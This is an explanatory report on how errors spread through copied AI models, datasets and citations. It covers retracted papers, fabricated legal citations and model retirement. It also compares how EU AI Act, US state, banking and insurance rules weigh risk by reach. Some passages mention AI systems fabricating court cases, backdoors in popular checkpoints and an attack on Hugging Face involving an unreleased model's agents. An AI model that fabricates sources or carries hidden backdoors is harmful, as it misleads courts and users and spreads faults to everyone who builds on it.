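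Errors in science are also hard to recall. A dataset of research papers contained about 12,200 that journals had retracted, and for 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction. In a separate sample, 53% of retracted papers received citations a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one of these late citations, while a single paper had 637 of the 2,210.

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors in EU law. When a model committed to one version of the text, it gave the wrong one 45% of the time. When shown both versions, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. But when labels gave each version's date and identified the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The retailer's new refund note should therefore carry a date and state which note it replaces.

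The study does not show that the datasets caused the wrong answers. A model trained on the legal data was no more likely to prefer the errors than the model it started from. A single AI model also did nearly all the reading and classifying. Gracia co-founded a company that makes tools for managing business knowledge.

Withdrawn datasets also tend to stay in use. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites work by Peng and colleagues, who found that three withdrawn image collections were still available through file sharing and in derived datasets, and that researchers had used them hundreds of times in papers months after their withdrawal. Use may eventually fade. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M, one of the three collections, in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count, though the two counts may have used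 different search methods.

Withdrawing or cleaning a dataset also does not change models that have already learned from it. In December 2023, the developers of LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, took it down after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. They released a cleaned version in August 2024. But *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, which have millions of users, had already trained on parts of the collection.

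Sometimes a correction only adds another version alongside the faulty one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists five widely used versions of miniF2F, a test of mathematical proof, some with undocumented corrections. Researchers often don't state which version they used, so readers can't tell whether a score comes from a version with the errors.

### Notices to people who built on a model

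A developer who can't correct other people's copies can at least warn the people who use them. Kim's study of retired models suggests that many will act late. An estimated 82% of the code changes came after the old model's shutdown date. With 60 to 76 days' notice, 79% to 97% of changes were late, depending on the model. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, about 13% were late. But for one model with six months' notice, 97% were still late. Projects that had already been through one retirement were late just as often the next time.

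These figures leave out projects that never changed their code. The developers in the study also had a strong reason to act, because the old model was going to stop working. A downloaded checkpoint with a known flaw keeps running, so warnings about it probably have less effect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can force a correction by switching the model off, but doing so will break applications whose developers missed the notice.

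Developers don't always update their own copies either. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared the timing of changes on GitHub, which held the training code, and Hugging Face, which held the checkpoints, for 325 model families. In the most common pattern (39.4% of families), work on the two sites hardly overlapped, with long delays between them. The researchers did not trace individual fixes, but they warn that fixes on one site may never reach the other.

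### Fabricated citations in human records

Copies are especially hard to recall once they leave AI systems. In 2023, a New York judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited many court cases ChatGPT had made up. By November 2026, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a public database cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most involved people without a lawyer. The same database had 979 cases on March 1, according to *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (Haber). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the UK alone.

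These totals measure how often people get caught, so better detection may explain part of the increase. They don't measure how far each fabrication spreads. For instance, a court that spots an invented case in a brief may have caught it before it spread.

Haber is more concerned about the fabricated references that nobody spots. Law firms reuse old briefs and researchers copy references from each other, so each repetition can make a false source look more established. Haber's examples of influential documents containing fabricated references include a White House health report, a machine-learning textbook and a journal article with 18 references that nobody could verify. But these examples do not trace a fabrication from one document to another, so there is no basis for estimating R.

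Retracted papers give some idea of how hard the clean-up could be. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) identified 833 of them cited on 900 Wikipedia pages. A journal can at least attach a notice to a retracted paper, and databases can pass the notice on. An invented paper has no publisher or page for a notice, so someone has to correct each document that cites it.

False statements about real cases are harder to find than invented cases, which anyone can check against court records. A careless correction can also leave such statements in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking its citations. The lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks from the fabricated quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Software that looks only for nonexistent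 cases or misquoted passages would probably find nothing wrong with the corrected brief.

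## Do regulators and insurers already weigh AI risk by reach?

Because an error is hard to undo once it has been copied, regulators have reason to pay extra attention to widely used systems before anything goes wrong. Bank supervisors have done something like this for more than a decade. AI laws mostly use computing power or revenue to decide which companies to cover, although the European Union's AI Act also lets regulators consider how many people use a model.

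### Reach in the EU AI Act

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because they could harm health, security, rights or society. The definition also comes close to describing fan-out, since it covers risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on a model.

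A model can enter this category in two ways, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The main one is through advanced capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token of text. A model with 8 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

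6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

calculations, a fourteenth of the threshold. A hundred million people could use such a model without triggering the presumption. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, questions whether training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, sign of a model's risk.

The European Commission can also put a model in the category by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities "or an impact equivalent" to them. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision, and two concern reach. One is the number of registered end users, with no threshold. The other is a high impact on the EU market because of reach, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Passing that number only gives the Commission a reason to consider the model, whereas passing the compute threshold normally puts a model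 in the category automatically.

It is also unclear whether reach alone could ever be enough. The definition ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities, but one of the Act's explanatory, non-binding recitals treats a significant market impact from reach as an alternative. In practice, capability matters more than reach. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

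### How to count a model's users

The business-user criterion is a rough measure of fan-out. A model that 2,000 retailers each use to serve 100,000 customers reaches 200 million people but falls below the threshold, while a model that 10,000 freelancers use for their own work meets it.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues propose that every company offering people access to a model, including a retailer with a chatbot, report its monthly users. Regulators would then add up the reports for each model. The researchers expect that a reporting threshold in the thousands of users would cover hundreds of companies, and that reach might count toward systemic risk once a model has millions of users. They reject download counts because these don't show how many people use a model, and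 surveys because most people don't know which version they are using.

Their count includes only people who interact with a model directly. It excludes people who only read AI-written articles, because otherwise almost every internet user would count toward every major model's reach. This is reasonable for a legal threshold, but it leaves out much of the copying that makes errors hard to retract.

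Röttger and colleagues mainly worry about bias, such as a slight political slant that gradually shifts the views of millions of people. They argue that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but that harm from it is almost certainly happening already. The first claim is convincing for a slight bias in everyday answers but less so for fan-out in general, because reach also multiplies severe faults, such as a backdoor in a popular checkpoint. The study deliberately leaves out models in critical settings such as hospitals and power grids, where a shared fault could do the most damage.

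### A threshold based only on users

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does select services by reach, putting extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in the press release *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT had passed this threshold as a search engine. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the service's risks to elections, public security, minors and users' well-being, among other things.

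OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold. But these are only some of ChatGPT's users, since it often answers without searching the web (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It is unclear how far the new duties cover those answers, though OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system".

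The designation also gives outside researchers a right to request data, which could help them study how an error spreads through ChatGPT's answers. However, a threshold is a crude way to weight risk, because a service that grows from 44 million to 46 million users takes on all of the extra duties at once.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

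An amendment to the Act took effect on July 27, a few days before these powers. It left Article 51 unchanged, so the compute threshold is still 10²⁵. But the AI Office now also supervises AI systems that are part of very large platforms and search engines, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. User numbers therefore help determine who supervises an AI system, even though they rarely determine which models have systemic risk. The amendment also postponed most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later.

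In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification would matter even more for reach, because outsiders can't count a model's users.

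### Compute and revenue in US state laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

Revenue is a sensible way to judge which companies can afford to comply, but it measures fan-out poorly. A developer that charges 50 banks $20 million a year each for a model earns $1 billion a year and meets the revenue threshold. A developer that gives away a checkpoint may earn almost nothing, even if 100,000 other developers build on it. The high compute threshold also excludes most small models, however popular they are.

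SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out many widely copied errors. It covers certain dangerous kinds of behaviour that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot flaw led to wrong refunds that cost 500 million users $5 each, the total would be $2.5 billion. But a wrong refund is not one of those kinds of behaviour, and it would be hard to call 500 million separate conversations a single incident.

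### How regulators treat important banks

Bank regulation comes much closer to weighting by fan-out. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, began scoring large banks on how much harm their failure would do to the financial system. It deliberately left out how likely a bank is to fail. The score gives equal weight to a bank's size, its links with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity, and its activity across borders. Banks with high scores must hold additional capital, equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-adjusted assets, so that they can absorb larger losses.

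The US Federal Reserve based its own version on a simple rule. If an important bank's failure would do five times as much harm as an ordinary large bank's, it should be a fifth as likely to fail, because then

(chance of failure) × (harm from failure)

is the same for both. The best split of review hours follows the same principle. An AI regulator could use the rule to decide how much testing a model needs. But bank supervisors have decades of losses from which to estimate how capital affects the chance of failure, and nobody has similar data on how testing affects the chance of a serious flaw in a model.

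The Basel score also shows why counting users is not enough to measure risk. A model that people can replace in an hour is less dangerous than an equally popular one built into thousands of programs.

Financial regulators have since extended this approach to technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, they directly oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. When choosing which suppliers to oversee, they consider how important those firms are and how easily the firms could switch to another supplier. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A similar UK regime took effect in January 2025 and lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers.

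Both regimes focus mainly on outages and cyberattacks. Financial authorities have also warned about a different problem, a model that keeps running but gives many banks the same bad advice. In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets among the main vulnerabilities. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that shared weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis.

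In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three suppliers made up 44% of the AI model providers that financial firms named. This is some evidence of concentration, but it doesn't show that the firms would make the same mistakes. A further report from the Financial Stability Board, in October 2025, found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI.

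### Why insurers fear many claims at once

Insurers have a direct financial reason to care about fan-out. They can pay for one customer's loss out of other customers' premiums only if most customers don't have losses at the same time. They use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one event will trigger many claims.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for AI errors, and each has a 1% chance per year of making a $100,000 claim. In one case, all the claims are independent. In the other, half the companies use the same model and claim only when it fails. The model fails in one year in 100, and all 5,000 companies then claim together. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a loss expected once in 200 years. The table assumes that investors want a return of 8% a year on this capital and that the insurer has no other costs.

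| | Independent claims | Half depend on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| One-in-200-year loss | about $12.7 million | about $505 million |
| Capital needed beyond average claims | $2.7 million | $495 million |
| Annual premium per company | about $1,020 | about $4,960 |

The average loss is the same, but the premium is almost five times as high because the insurer must keep much more money in reserve. The insurer could instead limit what it pays for any single event. With a limit of $50 million, each of the 5,000 companies would receive about $10,000 for its $100,000 loss.

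To set such a premium, the insurer would need to know which customers depend on the same model. That is hard to find out, because a customer may use software from a supplier that doesn't disclose the underlying model.

### What AI exclusions do

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In the same article, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

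Exclusions have since become easier to adopt. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts policy forms for US insurers, made available standard wording that removes generative AI from general liability cover. Brokers have been urging clients to check their policies, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI.

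Most policies still don't mention AI, though. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports on a study that found insurers divided over cover, with no clear standard. An insurer and a customer may disagree about whether an older policy covers an AI error, so payment isn't guaranteed. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new AI exclusions too, and notes that AI now helps with everything from marketing to screening job applicants. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organisations regularly use AI. An exclusion that applied to any loss with some connection to AI could therefore affect nearly every customer.

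John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in an interview that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He wants a more nuanced approach. Marsh has an interest in the outcome because brokers earn money by arranging cover, but the objection is a good one.

A broad exclusion doesn't weigh risk by reach. It denies cover both to a shop whose only AI assistant makes one mistake and to 5,000 companies that rely on the same faulty model, although only the second case could threaten the insurer. If insurers were concerned only about many claims from one cause, a limit per event would deal with that more precisely. They probably have other concerns too, such as having few past claims to base a price on.

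### Copies that nobody counts

The next table applies three ways of selecting AI systems to cases like those in earlier sections. Its columns use, in order, the EU's compute threshold, the revenue threshold in the state laws, and the number of direct users.

| Source of copied errors | Compute | Revenue | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flawed update to ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small, free checkpoint with hundreds of descendants | No | Usually not | Only if the parent itself is popular |
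| A flawed dataset that many developers use | No | No | No |
| A retailer's notes, which 1,000 assistants read | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's unreleased research model | Probably | Yes | No |

User counts, compute and revenue would each single out a popular product from a large company, so it makes little difference which one regulators use for such a product. They differ most on the unreleased model behind most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. It had no public users, so a user count would have put its reach at zero. Compute and revenue would probably have singled it out, though not because of how its agents communicated.

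Descendants can each fall below a user threshold even if their combined reach is large. A family of 610 descendants, the average mentioned earlier, would reach 12.2 million people if each had 20,000 users, but each would be far below a threshold of one million. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of a model developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

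The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the large public datasets they used. Regulators could count how often each dataset appears in these summaries and examine the most common ones first. The summaries wouldn't show whether a developer had removed a particular error, and they don't cover models outside the Act.

Regulators are unlikely to count how many assistants read a retailer's notes. The retailer can do that itself from its retrieval software's records, and it has to pay for the wrong refunds.
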